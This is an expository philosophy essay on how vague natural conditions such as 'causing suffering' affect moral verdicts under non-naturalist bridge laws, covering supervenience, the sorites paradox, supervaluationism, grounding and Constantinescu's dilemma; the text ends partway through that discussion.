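# Normative principles with vague natural antecedents

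## What are normative principles, and what makes a property vague?

A normative principle is a general claim about what makes things good or bad, what makes acts right or wrong, or what people have reason to do. Such principles usually link a verdict to a feature that ordinary description or science could identify. Examples include the principles that lying is wrong and that an act is right if it produces at least as much happiness as any alternative. People with very different moral theories accept the simpler principle that whatever causes suffering is to that extent bad. The qualification "to that extent" is needed because a painful vaccination is bad insofar as it hurts but may still be good overall.

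The condition in a principle of this kind (here, causing suffering) is its antecedent, and the verdict (being to that extent bad) is its consequent. It can be unclear whether the antecedent is met. Mara types all day to meet a deadline, and by evening she has a dull ache in her wrist. She notices it when she reaches for a cup and would rather be without it, but she forgets it for most of the evening. Did the deadline make her suffer? Her ache lies somewhere between a broken wrist, which would be suffering, and a trace of stiffness, which would not. More facts about her nerves or her mood might help a little, but we can easily imagine having all of them and still not knowing how to answer.

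Philosophers have mostly worked on the two halves of this puzzle separately. Metaethicists, who study what moral claims are about and what, if anything, makes them true, ask how a condition like suffering could make anything bad. The question of how a word like "suffering" can leave it unsettled whether a case counts is one about vagueness, which philosophers study in the philosophy of language and metaphysics.

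### Natural and normative properties

Natural properties, such as being in pain, being a lie and weighing seventy kilos, are the kind that the sciences and ordinary description deal with. Normative properties include being wrong, being good and being what one has reason to do. The line between them is hard to draw exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* lists eight ways of drawing it, including that natural properties are the subject matter of the natural sciences, that they figure in the laws of nature, and that they confer causal powers. G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) set the terms of the debate, once suggested that natural properties can exist by themselves in time. He dropped the idea after C. D. Broad pointed out that the brownness of a penny cannot exist by itself in time.

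Causing suffering counts as natural on most of these tests if "suffering" means a felt state that one could describe without calling it bad. The principle about suffering is a substantive claim only on this reading. People sometimes use "suffering" to mean an experience that is bad for whoever has it, which makes the principle close to a tautology.

Non-naturalism is the view that normative properties exist and are neither identical with nor reducible to natural ones. A non-naturalist can still accept a very tight link between the two, for example that everything pleasant is necessarily good, as long as she denies that being good is the same property as being pleasant. Moore's best-known argument for the view relies on questions that seem open. A competent speaker can grant that something is pleasant and still wonder whether it is good, but nobody who understands the words can grant that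 a man is a bachelor and wonder whether he is unmarried. The most direct explanation of why the first question seems open is that it is open, and that "good" does not mean "pleasant". Critics reply that people may miss a correct definition of a word they use perfectly well, much as fluent speakers fail to recognise the grammatical rules they follow. They add that two terms can differ in meaning and still pick out the same property, as "water" and "H2O" do.

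Philosophers also disagree about what the non-naturalist is denying. Leary, in *What is Non-Naturalism?*, observes that some take the denial to be about identity and others take it to be about which facts obtain in virtue of which. Leary's own proposal, as Fogal reports it in *Varieties of Normative Explanation*, appeals to the essences of properties, meaning what it is to have them. On this proposal, the essences of some normative properties involve something irreducibly normative and specify no natural condition sufficient for having the property. If badness is such a property, a full account of what it is to be bad could leave out suffering, and something other than the nature of badness would have to link the two.

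### Supervenience

That there is a link hardly anyone doubts. Suppose a second typist matches Mara in every natural respect, with the same wrist, the same ache and the same deadline in the same surroundings. It would be very odd to hold that Mara's deadline was bad to some extent and the other typist's was not. The general claim is that there is no normative difference without a natural difference, and its name is supervenience. Fogal and Risberg, in *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, give the standard formal version, in which *M* is the family of moral properties, *N* the family of natural ones, and the box stands for metaphysical necessity, roughly what could not have been otherwise in the strictest sense:

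(∀F in M)(∀x)[Fx → (∃G in N)(Gx & □(∀y)(Gy → Fy))]

If a thing has a moral property F, it also has some natural property G, possibly a very complicated one, and anything with G must have F.

A necessary connection of this sort calls for an explanation, and Vayrynen (2016) describes the resulting challenge that a metaethical theory that cannot supply a good one is in that respect worse than its rivals. Naturalists can easily give one. If badness is a natural property, then two things that differ in badness differ naturally, and there is nothing more to explain. Non-naturalists hold that normative and natural properties are distinct, so they must explain why things never differ in the first without differing in the second. Hattiangadi (2020), in *Moral supervenience*, argues that non-naturalists should instead give up supervenience, because even if utilitarianism is true and a trolley driver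 may kill one person to save five, one can conceive of a situation with the same natural facts in which he may not. Few have followed her so far, and Fogal and Risberg count rejecting supervenience as a disadvantage for any theory.

Supervenience is only a pattern, and it leaves open whether the natural facts *make* anything good or bad. To say that they do, philosophers use the notion of grounding, the relation in which one fact obtains in virtue of others. Fogal and Risberg illustrate it with a red barn. If someone painted the barn yesterday, that caused it to be red, but its being crimson grounds its being red now. The term is recent, but Berker notes that the idea already appears in the claim that an act is pious because the gods love it.

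### Bridge laws

If Mara's deadline was bad, a natural explanation is that it caused suffering and that causing suffering is bad. Fogal and Risberg think that explanations of particular moral facts generally have this structure. A particular natural fact (this was a lie) and a general moral principle (lying is wrong) together fully explain a particular moral fact (this was wrong). T. M. Scanlon drew a similar distinction in *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014). A "pure" normative fact, in his sense, is that a certain consideration would be a reason for anyone in certain circumstances to do a certain thing. "Mixed" facts, such as that Mara's ache gives her a reason to stop typing now, follow from the pure facts and the natural facts of the case.

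Gideon Rosen's name for this picture, in its non-naturalist form, is bridge-law non-naturalism. In *What is a Moral Law?* (2017) he defines it as the view that non-normative features of a thing, together with a general moral law, metaphysically ground the fact that the thing has a moral property. Anyone who holds it must state what form the laws have and when a fact of that form counts as a law, and philosophers of science face the same two tasks with laws of nature. The approaches that Rosen explores all give a moral law the form

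It is normatively necessary that whatever is F is G.

The law in the example is then that it is normatively necessary that whatever causes suffering is to that extent bad. If the deadline caused suffering, that fact and the law together ground its being to that extent bad.

The opening phrase excludes accidental truths. It might happen to be true that every promise anyone made in a certain room last year was a promise to do something wrong, but no moral law concerns that room. Rosen explains the phrase in *What is Normative Necessity?*, where he takes up a suggestion of the philosopher Kit Fine. A proposition is normatively necessary if and only if it would have been the case no matter how the non-normative facts had been. The claim that leaving people out in the snow is bad is true, given how human bodies work, but it would have been false of creatures who thrive in the cold, so it is not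 normatively necessary. The principle that whatever causes suffering is to that extent bad seems to hold however human bodies work. It seems to hold even in a world without sentient creatures, where it would have no instances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* makes the parallel point that genocide could be wrong even if nobody had ever committed it.

According to *The Modal Status of Moral Principles*, the conventional view is that pure moral principles hold with metaphysical necessity. Rosen thinks their necessity is weaker, partly because of non-naturalism. On Fine's account, metaphysically necessary truths hold in virtue of the natures of things. But if the nature of badness doesn't involve suffering, and the nature of suffering doesn't involve badness, then no natures make a principle linking the two metaphysically necessary. The principle would be more like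 a law of physics, true across a great range of possibilities but not all of them. In *Scanlon's modal metaphysics*, Rosen (2017) recommends this position to Scanlon as the best fit with his other commitments. The drawback is that natural facts would then fix the moral ones only across the worlds where the actual moral laws hold.

### Why non-naturalists want laws

Non-naturalists can use moral principles to give a short answer to the challenge about supervenience, which is an answer Fogal and Risberg call "Divide and Conquer". The moral character of a particular thing depends on its natural properties and on the moral principles. If the principles are metaphysically necessary, they are the same in every possible world, so two things with the same natural properties cannot differ morally.

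Bhogal, in *Moral Principle Explanations of Supervenience*, finds the strategy appealing and gives a further reason for it. We don't think it is a coincidence that one act of lying after another is wrong, just as physicists don't think it is a coincidence that massive bodies attract one another. A law would explain the regularity. But Bhogal doubts that the laws explain supervenience itself. Suppose the true principle is that acts are right if they maximise utility. If that principle had been false and some rival true, the moral would still have supervened on the natural, so the principle makes no difference to whether supervenience holds. Some feature that all candidate principles share might make the difference, but then we need to explain why moral principles must have that feature. This seems a fair objection to the strategy as a complete answer to the challenge, but it doesn't weaken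 the reasons for thinking that laws help to explain particular moral facts.

Berker's objection goes deeper, because he denies even that. On his view, as Fogal and Risberg present it, an act that is a lie is wrong *fully* because it is a lie. The principle that lying is wrong sums up many explanations of this kind and adds nothing to any of them. The difficulty comes partly from the form of principles. The generalisation "all acts that cause suffering are bad" seems to hold because each of those acts is bad. If so, it cannot also be what makes any of them bad. In his talk on normative explanation, Fogal extends this objection even to generalisations that are not accidental, which seems to threaten Rosen's formula as well. Following the philosopher Martin Glazier, he favours treating a law as a general connection between two kinds of fact, with a special operator in place of "all". In *How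 Principles Ground* (2019), David Enoch replies to Berker by distinguishing normative from metaphysical grounding, and argues that this distinction allows principles to remain among the grounds.

In *Moral laws and moral worth*, Salinger prefers a halfway position to bridge-law non-naturalism. On this view, which he calls grounding-law non-naturalism, the law explains why the natural fact grounds the moral one but is not itself part of the ground. Someone who helps a friend because the friend is in need seems to deserve more credit than someone who helps because helping is right, and he argues that this is harder to accommodate if the law is among the things that make the act right.

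Fogal thinks it plausible that nothing further explains the most basic principles. If someone asks why suffering is bad, he suggests, the natural answer is that it just is.

### Borderline cases and the sorites

So far, this report has treated "causes suffering" as though everything either clearly causes suffering or clearly does not. Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, introduces vagueness with the example of a kitten. A day-old cat is clearly a kitten, and a fifteen-year-old cat clearly is not. Cornelius, a one-year-old cat, is a borderline case because "kitten" neither clearly applies to him nor clearly fails to apply. A term is vague if it has borderline cases, or could have them, with no apparent sharp cut-off. The same goes for the property that the term stands for, though it is disputed whether properties themselves are ever vague. Vagueness in this sense is different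 from mere lack of information, since knowing Cornelius's exact age would not settle whether he is a kitten.

"Suffering" is vague along several dimensions. Aches vary in how strong they are, how long they last, how much they hold a person's attention, and how much she minds them. Dougherty notes that a term can have borderline cases without being based on a single scale. His example is "morally responsible person", which depends on a cluster of capacities that someone may have only in part. Mara's ache could be borderline in that way too, since she minds it but hardly attends to it.

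A single scale is enough to cause a problem, however. Suppose there are 1,001 aches, numbered from 0 to 1,000. Ache 0 is no ache at all, ache 1,000 is agony, and each differs from the next by too little for anyone to feel. The problem arises from the following argument.

1. Ache 1,000 is suffering.
2. For every number *n* from 1 to 1,000, if ache *n* is suffering, then ache *n* − 1 is suffering.
3. Therefore ache 0 is suffering.

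The first premise is beyond doubt. The second is very tempting, because it is hard to see how a difference that nobody can feel could separate suffering from its absence. But if we start from agony and apply the second premise one thousand times, we conclude that a person with a perfectly comfortable wrist is suffering. The argument works equally well in reverse. If we start from the fact that ache 0 is not suffering and add one imperceptible step at a time, we conclude that agony is not suffering either. This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. In ordinary logic, denying the second premise means accepting that for some *n*, ache *n* is suffering and ache *n* − 1 is not, which looks like the sharp cut-off that vague words seem to lack.

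Moral terms also produce sorites series. In Dougherty's example, it is permissible to terminate a single-celled zygote rather than a cat, and the series runs from that zygote to a three-year-old child, one millisecond of development at a time.

Accounts of vagueness fall into three groups, according to where they locate its source. Semantic accounts locate it in language. On this view, people's use of "suffering" has never settled whether the word applies to an ache like Mara's, so "Mara is suffering" has no determinate truth value, even though the world itself is precise.

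On an epistemic account, vagueness comes from a special kind of ignorance. There is a sharp boundary between aches that count as suffering and aches that do not, and Mara's ache falls on one side or the other. But nobody can find out which, because the boundary depends on tiny details of how a whole community uses the word "suffering".

On an ontic account (Dougherty's term is "metaphysical"), the vagueness comes from the world itself. It is unsettled whether Mara's ache has the property of being suffering, and it would remain unsettled even for an omniscient being who spoke a perfectly precise language.

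A single account of vagueness need not cover every word. Someone might hold that "kitten" is vague for semantic reasons and that "feline", which names a natural kind, is vague for ontic reasons.

### Precisifications and the operator D

A vague term can be made exact in many ways. Suppose a clinic decides that an ache counts as suffering if its number is 250 or higher. This rule would be a precisification, an admissible way of making the term exact. Another clinic might choose 340 without misusing the word. A rule that drew the line at 900 would be inadmissible because it would exclude clear cases of suffering. A rule that counted ache 300 but not the worse ache 310 would also be inadmissible. Let the admissible precisifications be those that draw the line at a whole number from 200 to 400, and let Mara's ache be number 300.

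Supervaluationism is a theory of truth for vague language on which a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "Ache 700 is suffering" is true and "ache 50 is suffering" is false. "Ache 300 is suffering" holds if the line is at 250 and fails if it is at 340, so it is neither true nor false. Many compound sentences about ache 300 are still true because they hold wherever the line falls. Examples are "ache 300 is either suffering or not suffering" and "if ache 300 is suffering, then so is ache 310".

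The theory also offers an explanation of what goes wrong in the sorites. Wherever one draws the line, the second premise fails at some number, so the premise is false. But that number changes with the line, so it is not true of any particular step in the series that suffering stops there. Supervaluationists think this explains why the premise is so tempting. The theory also implies that "there is a last ache that counts as suffering", counting downwards from agony, is true, even though it is not true of any particular ache that it is the last. Many philosophers find this hard to accept.

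"D p", where D is read "determinately", means that p holds and is not a borderline matter. Let *s* be the sentence that Mara is suffering. Her case is borderline when neither D *s* nor D not-*s* holds. The failure of D *s* does not imply that she is determinately not suffering, since D *s* also fails in borderline cases. The two claims are easy to confuse because "it is not determinate that she suffers" sounds in ordinary speech much like "she does not". On the supervaluationist reading, "D p" is true when p is true on every admissible precisification, so D(*s* or not-*s*) is true of Mara even though neither D *s* nor D not-*s* is.

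The other accounts can use the same operator but explain it differently. For an epistemicist, "D p" means roughly that p is true and that the word's hidden boundary does not prevent us from knowing it. On an ontic account, it means that the world has settled that p.

The limits of 200 and 400 are too precise. Nobody could defend the claim that ache 400 is the mildest ache that is determinately suffering while ache 399 is borderline. "Admissible" is also vague, and so, it seems, is "determinately". Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and we can express it by repeating D. An ache a little above 400 might be determinately suffering without its being determinate that it is. In that case, D p would hold but D D p would not.

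## What follows for the verdict when the antecedent is vague?

If it is borderline whether Mara's deadline caused suffering, it follows from some principles, but not others, that it is also borderline whether the deadline was bad. The main difference is whether the principle gives only a sufficient condition for badness or one that is also necessary.

Let *a* be the deadline, N the property of causing suffering, and M the property of being bad to some extent. The deadline clearly caused the ache, but the ache is borderline suffering, so neither D N*a* nor D not-N*a* holds.

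### Two-way laws

Someone who thinks that suffering is the only bad thing there is accepts a two-way law, on which a thing is bad to some extent if and only if it causes suffering. Suppose that this law holds determinately:

D ∀x(Nx ↔ Mx)

To get a result from this, we need to assume that truths of logic are determinate and that if D(if p then q) and D p, then D q. The second assumption is the counterpart of axiom K for necessity in modal logic. It follows from supervaluationism, because if "if p then q" and "p" are both true wherever one draws the line, so is "q". The argument then goes as follows.

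1. What holds determinately of everything holds determinately of the deadline, so D(N*a* ↔ M*a*).
2. If the deadline were determinately bad, it would follow that it determinately caused suffering. It did not, so it is not determinately bad.
3. If the deadline were determinately not bad, it would follow that it determinately did not cause suffering. That is not so either, so it is not determinately not bad.
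4. Therefore the deadline is a borderline case of badness.

This proves that the verdict is borderline without explaining why. One explanation is that destroying a nineteen-week embryo is a borderline case of a permissible act because the embryo is a borderline case of a person. Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, thinks that this explanation needs a further theory. If vagueness is a matter of language, it explains a fact about the word "permissible" by a fact about the word "person", and it is not obvious why loose conventions for one word should affect the other. The further theory might connect the two words by definition. Or it might make permissibility depend on what a legal code, a social contract or an ideal adviser would allow, where the code, contract or advice itself contains the word "person".

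The derivation depends here on the D in front of the law. On a semantic account, the D requires the law to be true however we make "suffering" and "bad" exact, so if we move the line for suffering from ache 250 to ache 340, the line for badness has to move too. Fine, in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, calls such links among borderline statements "penumbral connections". "Red" and "pink" have such a link because nobody can properly draw the lines so that one patch is both. It is harder to see why "suffering" and "bad" should have one if, as non-naturalists think, being bad is a quite different property from causing suffering.

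### Three claims that conflict

Suppose now that badness is sharp. The derivation then shows that the following claims cannot all be true.

- Some things are borderline cases of causing suffering.
- Everything is either determinately bad or determinately not bad.
- It is determinate that a thing is bad if and only if it causes suffering.

Any two of them imply that the third is false. For example, suppose that badness begins at exactly ache 300. Suffering has 201 admissible lines, one at each whole number from 200 to 400, and the two-way law is true only on the line at 300. If we draw the line at 250, ache 270 is suffering but not bad, so the law is false. The law as a whole is therefore neither true nor false.

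The conflict arises even if no one actually has a borderline ache. On Rosen's account, moral laws would have held whatever the non-normative facts had been, so a merely possible ache like Mara's is enough, as long as the law would still be determinate and badness would still be sharp.

### One-way laws

Most people think that other things are bad besides suffering. Their law runs in one direction only:

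D ∀x(Nx → Mx)

We can still show that the deadline is not determinately *not* bad, because if it were determinately not bad, it would determinately not have caused suffering. But we can no longer infer suffering from badness, so the deadline may be either determinately bad or borderline. A law that states only a necessary condition, such as "an act is wrong only if it harms somebody", has the reverse effect. If it is borderline whether an act harms somebody, the act is not determinately wrong, but it may well be determinately permissible.

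So a one-way law allows a vague antecedent and a sharp verdict to coexist, but, surprisingly, it then makes every borderline case of causing suffering determinately bad. If badness is sharp, the deadline is either determinately bad or determinately not bad, and we have just ruled out the latter. The same reasoning applies to every other borderline case. The law has to hold even if we draw the line for suffering at 200, so badness cannot begin any higher than that. Ache 201 counts as suffering on only two of the 201 admissible lines, yet whatever causes it is determinately bad. Someone who started out believing only that suffering is bad and that badness is sharp now has to believe that the causes of a great many aches are determinately bad, even though hardly anyone would call those aches suffering.

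### The missing ground

Perhaps we can live with that, since even slight aches are unpleasant. But according to bridge-law non-naturalism, the law and the fact that the deadline caused suffering would together ground the deadline's badness, and it is not determinate that the deadline caused suffering. Ó Conaill and Pearson (2023) defend a general requirement that a fact that has grounds can obtain only if some fact or facts that ground it obtain. The deadline's badness obtains determinately, but it is not determinate that the only ground the law provides for it obtains.

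Richardson (2023), in *Derivative Indeterminacy*, uses the term *determinate full ground* for a full ground made up entirely of facts that determinately obtain. The suffering law could be part of such a ground, but the fact that the deadline caused suffering could not, because it does not determinately obtain. Salinger's alternative, on which the law explains the grounding connection without being part of the ground, does not help, because the natural fact must still obtain to ground anything.

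An obvious remedy is to add more laws. Perhaps breaking promises is also bad, and so is deceiving people, and so on through a list of natural properties N₁, N₂, …, Nₖ. Each law on the list runs in one direction:

∀x(N₁x → Mx), ∀x(N₂x → Mx), …, ∀x(Nₖx → Mx)

Now add the requirement that nothing is bad unless one of these laws, together with a natural fact, grounds its badness. For the law about Nᵢ to do that, the thing in question must have Nᵢ. So whatever is bad has at least one property on the list. The laws themselves guarantee the converse, and putting the two together gives

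∀x(Mx ↔ (N₁x ∨ N₂x ∨ … ∨ Nₖx))

This is a two-way law whose antecedent is a long disjunction. If all the laws are determinate, and it is also determinate that badness always needs a ground in one of them, then the two-way law is determinate too. By the earlier result, badness can then be sharp only if the whole disjunction is sharp. The individual properties may all be vague, as long as the disjunction itself has no borderline cases.

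One might try to arrange this by adding a law that whatever is a borderline case of causing suffering is bad. The badness of Mara's deadline would then have a determinate ground, since the deadline is determinately borderline. Richardson argues that this kind of structure is coherent. Determinate facts, such as the exact character of Mara's ache, can ground the fact that it is indeterminate whether she is suffering, even though they do not ground her suffering. But it is odd to think that a deadline could be bad because it is unsettled whether it causes suffering. The law also moves the problem elsewhere. Because of higher-order vagueness, it will be unclear somewhere around ache 200 whether an ache is a borderline case of suffering or clearly not suffering, and so whether the new law applies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, some philosophers, including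 Crispin Wright, deny that there is an open-ended series of borderline cases of borderline cases. For them the extra law might work, but they would still have to explain why badness should begin where it does.

Soames (2023), in *The Possibility of Partial Definition*, offers a different model, on which the rules for a vague predicate give sufficient conditions for its applying and for its not applying, but some objects meet neither. Moral laws could work the same way. Whatever causes an ache of 400 or above is bad, whatever causes nothing worse than an ache below 200 is not bad, and no law covers the aches between. But if badness always needs a ground, anything without a ground for being bad isn't bad, so the gap closes and badness begins abruptly at 400. To keep the gap open, we would have to insist that *not* being bad also needs a ground. An act that causes an ache of 300 and has no other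 relevant feature would then have a ground for neither, and badness would no longer have a sharp boundary.

### Verdicts that survive

A verdict is often determinate even when one antecedent is vague. Suppose Mara's employer had promised not to give her any deadlines that week. The deadline clearly broke this promise, and whatever breaks a promise is to that extent bad. So the deadline was determinately bad to some extent, and its badness has a determinate full ground in the broken promise together with the law about promises. It is still unsettled whether Mara suffered, but that can affect at most how bad the deadline was.

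In the second kind of case, no single ground is determinate. Suppose Mara's sister promised to visit that evening if Mara was suffering and to phone her if she wasn't, but did neither. If we draw the line at 250, Mara was suffering and her sister failed to make a promised visit (N₁). If we draw it at 340, Mara wasn't suffering and her sister failed to make a promised call (N₂). Suppose that both failures are wrong. "N₁ or N₂" is true of the sister's conduct wherever the line falls, so it is determinate that she acted wrongly. But it is indeterminate whether she wronged Mara by not visiting or by not phoning.

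Supervaluationists accept this disjunction for the same reason that they accept "ache 300 is either suffering or not suffering". Dorr (2005), in *Supervaluationism*, approaches such disjunctions through conjunctions. "The patch is both red and pink" seems simply false, even of a patch on the border between the two colours. If we deny this conjunction, then by ordinary logic we have to accept that the patch is either not red or not pink. That disjunction is true although each half is borderline.

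It is less clear that such a disjunction can *ground* anything. A disjunction is usually true because one of its disjuncts is true. In Richardson's example, "P or Q" is true because "P" is true. In the sister's case, neither disjunct is determinately true. A supervaluationist can reply that on every way of drawing the line, some disjunct is true and does the grounding. On this view, it is determinate that one of the sister's two failures makes her conduct wrong, but not determinate which one. This claim has the same form as "there is a mildest ache that counts as suffering", and people who doubt one will probably doubt the other.

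Supervaluationists cannot argue by cases that either staying away or not phoning was determinately wrong. The argument would be that if Mara was suffering, staying away was determinately wrong, and if she wasn't, not phoning was, so one or the other was determinately wrong. But if truth is truth on every precisification and a valid argument is one that preserves it, a conclusion can follow from each of two disjuncts without following from their disjunction. Williamson (2018) discusses this problem in *Supervaluationism and good reasoning*, building on work by Delia Graff Fara.

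Another reply specifies which fact grounds a vague claim. Alexander Pruss (2013), in the blog post *Vagueness and grounding*, suggested that any true precisification of the claim grounds it. Brian Cutter pointed out in the comments that a borderline claim and its negation both have true precisifications, so both would have grounds. The SOPhiA conference talk *Symmetrical Grounds of Metaphysical Indeterminacy* (2026) defends a principle close to this result, that whatever grounds an indeterminate fact also grounds its negation. If that is right, the state of Mara's wrist supports "she was suffering" and "she was not" equally, and neither looks like a good basis for a determinate verdict.

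Cutter ended up preferring a different proposal, on which each true precisification of a claim *partly* grounds it, and all its precisifications together *fully* ground it if all of them are true. "Mara was suffering" then has only a partial ground. But every precisification of "the sister failed to make a promised visit or failed to make a promised call" is true, and the number of the ache, the wording of the promise and the trip to the cinema settle each one. The disjunction therefore has a full ground although neither disjunct does. As Cutter noted, we would have to give up the usual definition of a partial ground as part of a full one. But the proposal gives a determinate ground in just the cases where the verdict seems determinate, and I know of no more natural way to get that result.

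### What changes on other theories of vagueness

The results about one-way and two-way laws need only the rule about D and some ordinary logic, so they do not depend on supervaluationism as a theory of language. People who trace vagueness to ignorance or to the world can accept both. Richardson's account, for instance, is about facts rather than sentences. A fact determinately obtains if it obtains in every "precisificational possibility", roughly every way of looking at the world that makes it precise, and the rule about D follows as before. The results also avoid the forms of argument that Williamson says supervaluationists must restrict, such as contraposition. The derivation does move from "whatever is bad causes suffering" to "whatever does not cause suffering is not bad", but this step takes place inside the law, on one precisification at a time, where logic is entirely classical.

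An epistemicist can also hold that suffering and badness have hidden boundaries that happen to coincide. The two-way law would then be true but not determinately true.

Degree theories make a bigger difference. On these theories, truth comes in degrees from 0 (wholly false) to 1 (wholly true). Writing v(p) for the degree to which p is true, a common version has these rules:

v(not p) = 1 − v(p)

v(p or q) = the larger of v(p) and v(q)

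v(if p then q) = 1 if v(q) is at least v(p), and otherwise 1 − v(p) + v(q)

Suppose it is true to degree 0.5 that the deadline caused suffering. If the two-way law is wholly true, then it is true to degree 0.5 that the deadline was bad. If only the one-way law is wholly true, then it is true to at least degree 0.5 that the deadline was bad. These degrees of truth do not measure how bad the deadline was. Degree theories therefore yield a slightly stronger conclusion than that the deadline was not determinately not bad.

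A vague antecedent still conflicts with a sharp verdict. If claims about badness can only have degree 0 or 1, then the two-way law is true of the deadline to degree 0.5 at most. A general law is no truer than its least true instance, so the law is at most half true. The broken promise to Mara still gives a determinate verdict, because the larger of 0.5 and 1 is 1.

Her sister's case is harder for the degree theory. The theory gives degree 0.5 to "Mara was suffering or she was not", and also to the claim that the sister broke her promise, although she neither came nor phoned. This seems wrong to me, and it is a version of an old complaint. Smith (2017), in *Undead argument*, defends degree theories against the charge that they clash with the way people ordinarily use compound sentences about borderline cases. The drawback of the supervaluationist's answer is that the status of a disjunction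 no longer depends only on the status of its parts. Donnelly (2025), in *Vagueness without truth functionality?*, says that a disjunction of two indeterminate statements may be true or indeterminate, depending on its content.

### Pruss's reverse argument

The reasoning so far starts from a vague antecedent, but in another blog post Pruss starts from the verdict. He thinks moral obligation is the one normative property that overrides all the others. If "obligation" were vague in the supervaluationist's sense, it would have several admissible precisifications, each presumably a normative property. But only one property can override all the others, so "obligation" can have only one admissible precisification.

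Pruss himself raises the objection that "above" might be vague too. We could then make "obligation" and "above" precise together, so that on each precisification, obligation is above everything else in the corresponding sense of "above". He replies that this betrays the original idea, because people who believe that morality overrides convenience do not just mean that it does so in some sense of "overrides".

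He concludes that there is no vagueness about obligation, except perhaps the kind that comes from ignorance. From this he infers that it cannot be vague whether something is a person, since it would then be vague whether we owe that thing respect. He also suggests that the argument may rule out nearly all vagueness. Suppose he promises to become bald and has a little hair left. Then he has an obligation to remove some hair if and only if he is not bald. So if obligation is never vague, it seems that baldness isn't either.

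In both examples Pruss keeps the sharp verdict and the determinate law, and rejects the vagueness of the antecedent. That is valid if the law is two-way, but it may not be. The familiar principle about persons is that *if* something is a person, we owe it respect. With a sharp verdict, this one-way principle implies that we determinately owe respect to borderline persons, and personhood can still be vague. The argument also needs it to be true that we owe the relevant kind of respect *only* to persons, which is false if we owe some of the same treatment to animals or to the dead. We could stipulate that we mean the respect we owe only to persons, but then it is much less appealing to assume that this sort of respect has sharp limits.

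Pruss could raise the missing-ground problem here and ask what grounds our obligation to a borderline person. This is a fair question, but it shows at most that the disjunction of *all* the grounds for respect must be sharp. Personhood might still be one vague ground among them.

Kerckhove and Waller argued that because "person" is vague, it is useless in the debate about abortion. McBrayer rejects this inference in *Foetal Personhood, Vagueness and Abortion*, and the rule about D supports him. If the law that we owe respect to persons is determinate, then we determinately owe respect to every determinate person, however many borderline persons there are.

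The promise about baldness is a better example for Pruss, because the content of the promise seems to supply a two-way link. But that link could make the obligation vague as easily as it could make baldness precise. Someone who is more confident that "bald" is vague than that obligation is always sharp will conclude that Pruss can have a borderline obligation to cut his hair. I think most people should be more confident that "bald" is vague, since the evidence that baldness has borderline cases is about as good as such evidence gets, and the claim about obligation rests on a picture of morality that many would question. One could also reject the two-way link. Perhaps a promise to become bald commits one to becoming *determinately* bald, in which case a borderline-bald promiser determinately has to keep cutting.

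A commenter on the post proposed another alternative, in which "obligatory" stands for just one property but it is sometimes unsettled in the world itself whether an act has that property. This would explain borderline obligations without several precisifications of "obligation". Pruss objected that it requires propositions that are neither true nor false, which he is unwilling to accept.

### Ways out of the conflict

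To keep a sharp verdict and a determinate two-way law, we have to give up the vague antecedent. The real law might mention an exact condition of the nervous system instead of suffering, with "suffering is bad" as a rough everyday summary. The view that only precise matters can be important in themselves would support this, but Spencer (2022) argues against that view and holds that if there are any vague propositions, some of them matter in themselves. But Spencer's handout for the paper leaves open that pain does not matter in itself if it is vague, which is awkward for a law about suffering.

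A second possibility is to accept that badness is vague. In *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, Asgeirsson describes Russ Shafer-Landau's view that some real moral properties have indeterminate extensions. For example, there may be no fact of the matter about whether some action is generous, even though generosity is real. This view fits the derivation for two-way laws very well, but Constantinescu argues in *Moral Vagueness* that non-naturalists get into trouble whether they take moral properties to be vague or sharp.

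We could also deny that the law is determinate. Elizabeth Barnes has argued that determinate facts cannot ground indeterminate ones, and Richardson reports a reply by Mariani that the grounding connections may themselves be indeterminate. A non-naturalist might say the same about the connection between suffering and badness. But on the bridge-law view, the law is part of the ground of every case of badness that falls under it. If it isn't determinate that the law holds, then even the badness of agony, as clear a case of suffering as there could be, loses its determinate full ground unless some other law covers it.

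The remaining option is to keep only one-way laws. Someone who takes this option can hold that badness is sharp and suffering is vague. But they must then either find a sharp set of conditions that together cover everything bad, or accept that some things are bad without any law that makes them so.

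## Why is vagueness a special problem for non-naturalists?

Some stones on the lower slopes of Mount Everest are neither clearly part of the mountain nor clearly not part of it. Any such stone is also a borderline part of Chomolungma, which needs no further explanation because "Chomolungma" is the Tibetan name for Everest. A naturalist who thinks that being bad to some extent just is causing suffering can treat Mara's deadline in the same way. If it is borderline whether the deadline caused suffering, it is also borderline whether it was bad to some extent, because on this view the two properties are identical.

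Non-naturalists think badness and suffering are two distinct properties. They therefore need to explain why borderline cases of one should be borderline cases of the other or, if they are not, where the borderline cases of badness come from. Answering the supervenience challenge doesn't settle this. If badness began at exactly ache 300, supervenience would hold, because no two things would differ in badness without differing naturally. But badness would then have a sharp boundary even though suffering is vague.

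### Constantinescu's dilemma

In 2014 Constantinescu developed this difficulty into a dilemma, in response to a popular defence of moral realism. Critics of realism say that if there were moral facts, careful people would not disagree about them for so long. Russ Shafer-Landau replied that some moral questions have no determinate answer, so even ideal inquirers would not agree about them, and Derek Parfit made a similar suggestion. Constantinescu thinks non-naturalists cannot use this reply. He takes their view, in the robust form that Shafer-Landau defends, to consist of seven theses.

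- **Cognitivism:** moral sentences express beliefs, and so can be true or false.
- **Correspondence:** they are true when they correspond to moral facts.
- **Atomism:** a moral fact consists in something's having a moral property.
- **Objectivism:** moral facts and properties do not depend on anyone's mind.
- **Supervenience:** there is no moral difference without a natural one.
- **Non-reductivism:** moral facts and properties are of their own kind.
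- **Rationalism:** moral facts by their nature give people reasons.

Not every non-naturalist accepts the whole list. Scanlon plays down the idea that talk of normative properties commits us to extra things in the world, and Parfit sometimes does too. The dilemma applies to people who accept that commitment.

Constantinescu gives five signs that moral words are vague, which "honest" illustrates if we assume that only the number of lies a person has told matters. One person can be more honest than another, but not by any exact amount, even if we know both totals (imprecise gradability). The other four signs are familiar from the series of aches. Honesty has no exact threshold (boundarilessness) and has borderline cases (borderlineness). One more tiny lie never seems enough to end it (tolerance), which leads by small steps to the conclusion that someone who has told a million lies is honest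 (soriticality). A strict Kantian might say that honesty ends with the first lie, but there are many other examples. Taking 5,000 millilitres of blood from someone for a test is wrong and taking one isn't, but no single millilitre seems to make the difference.

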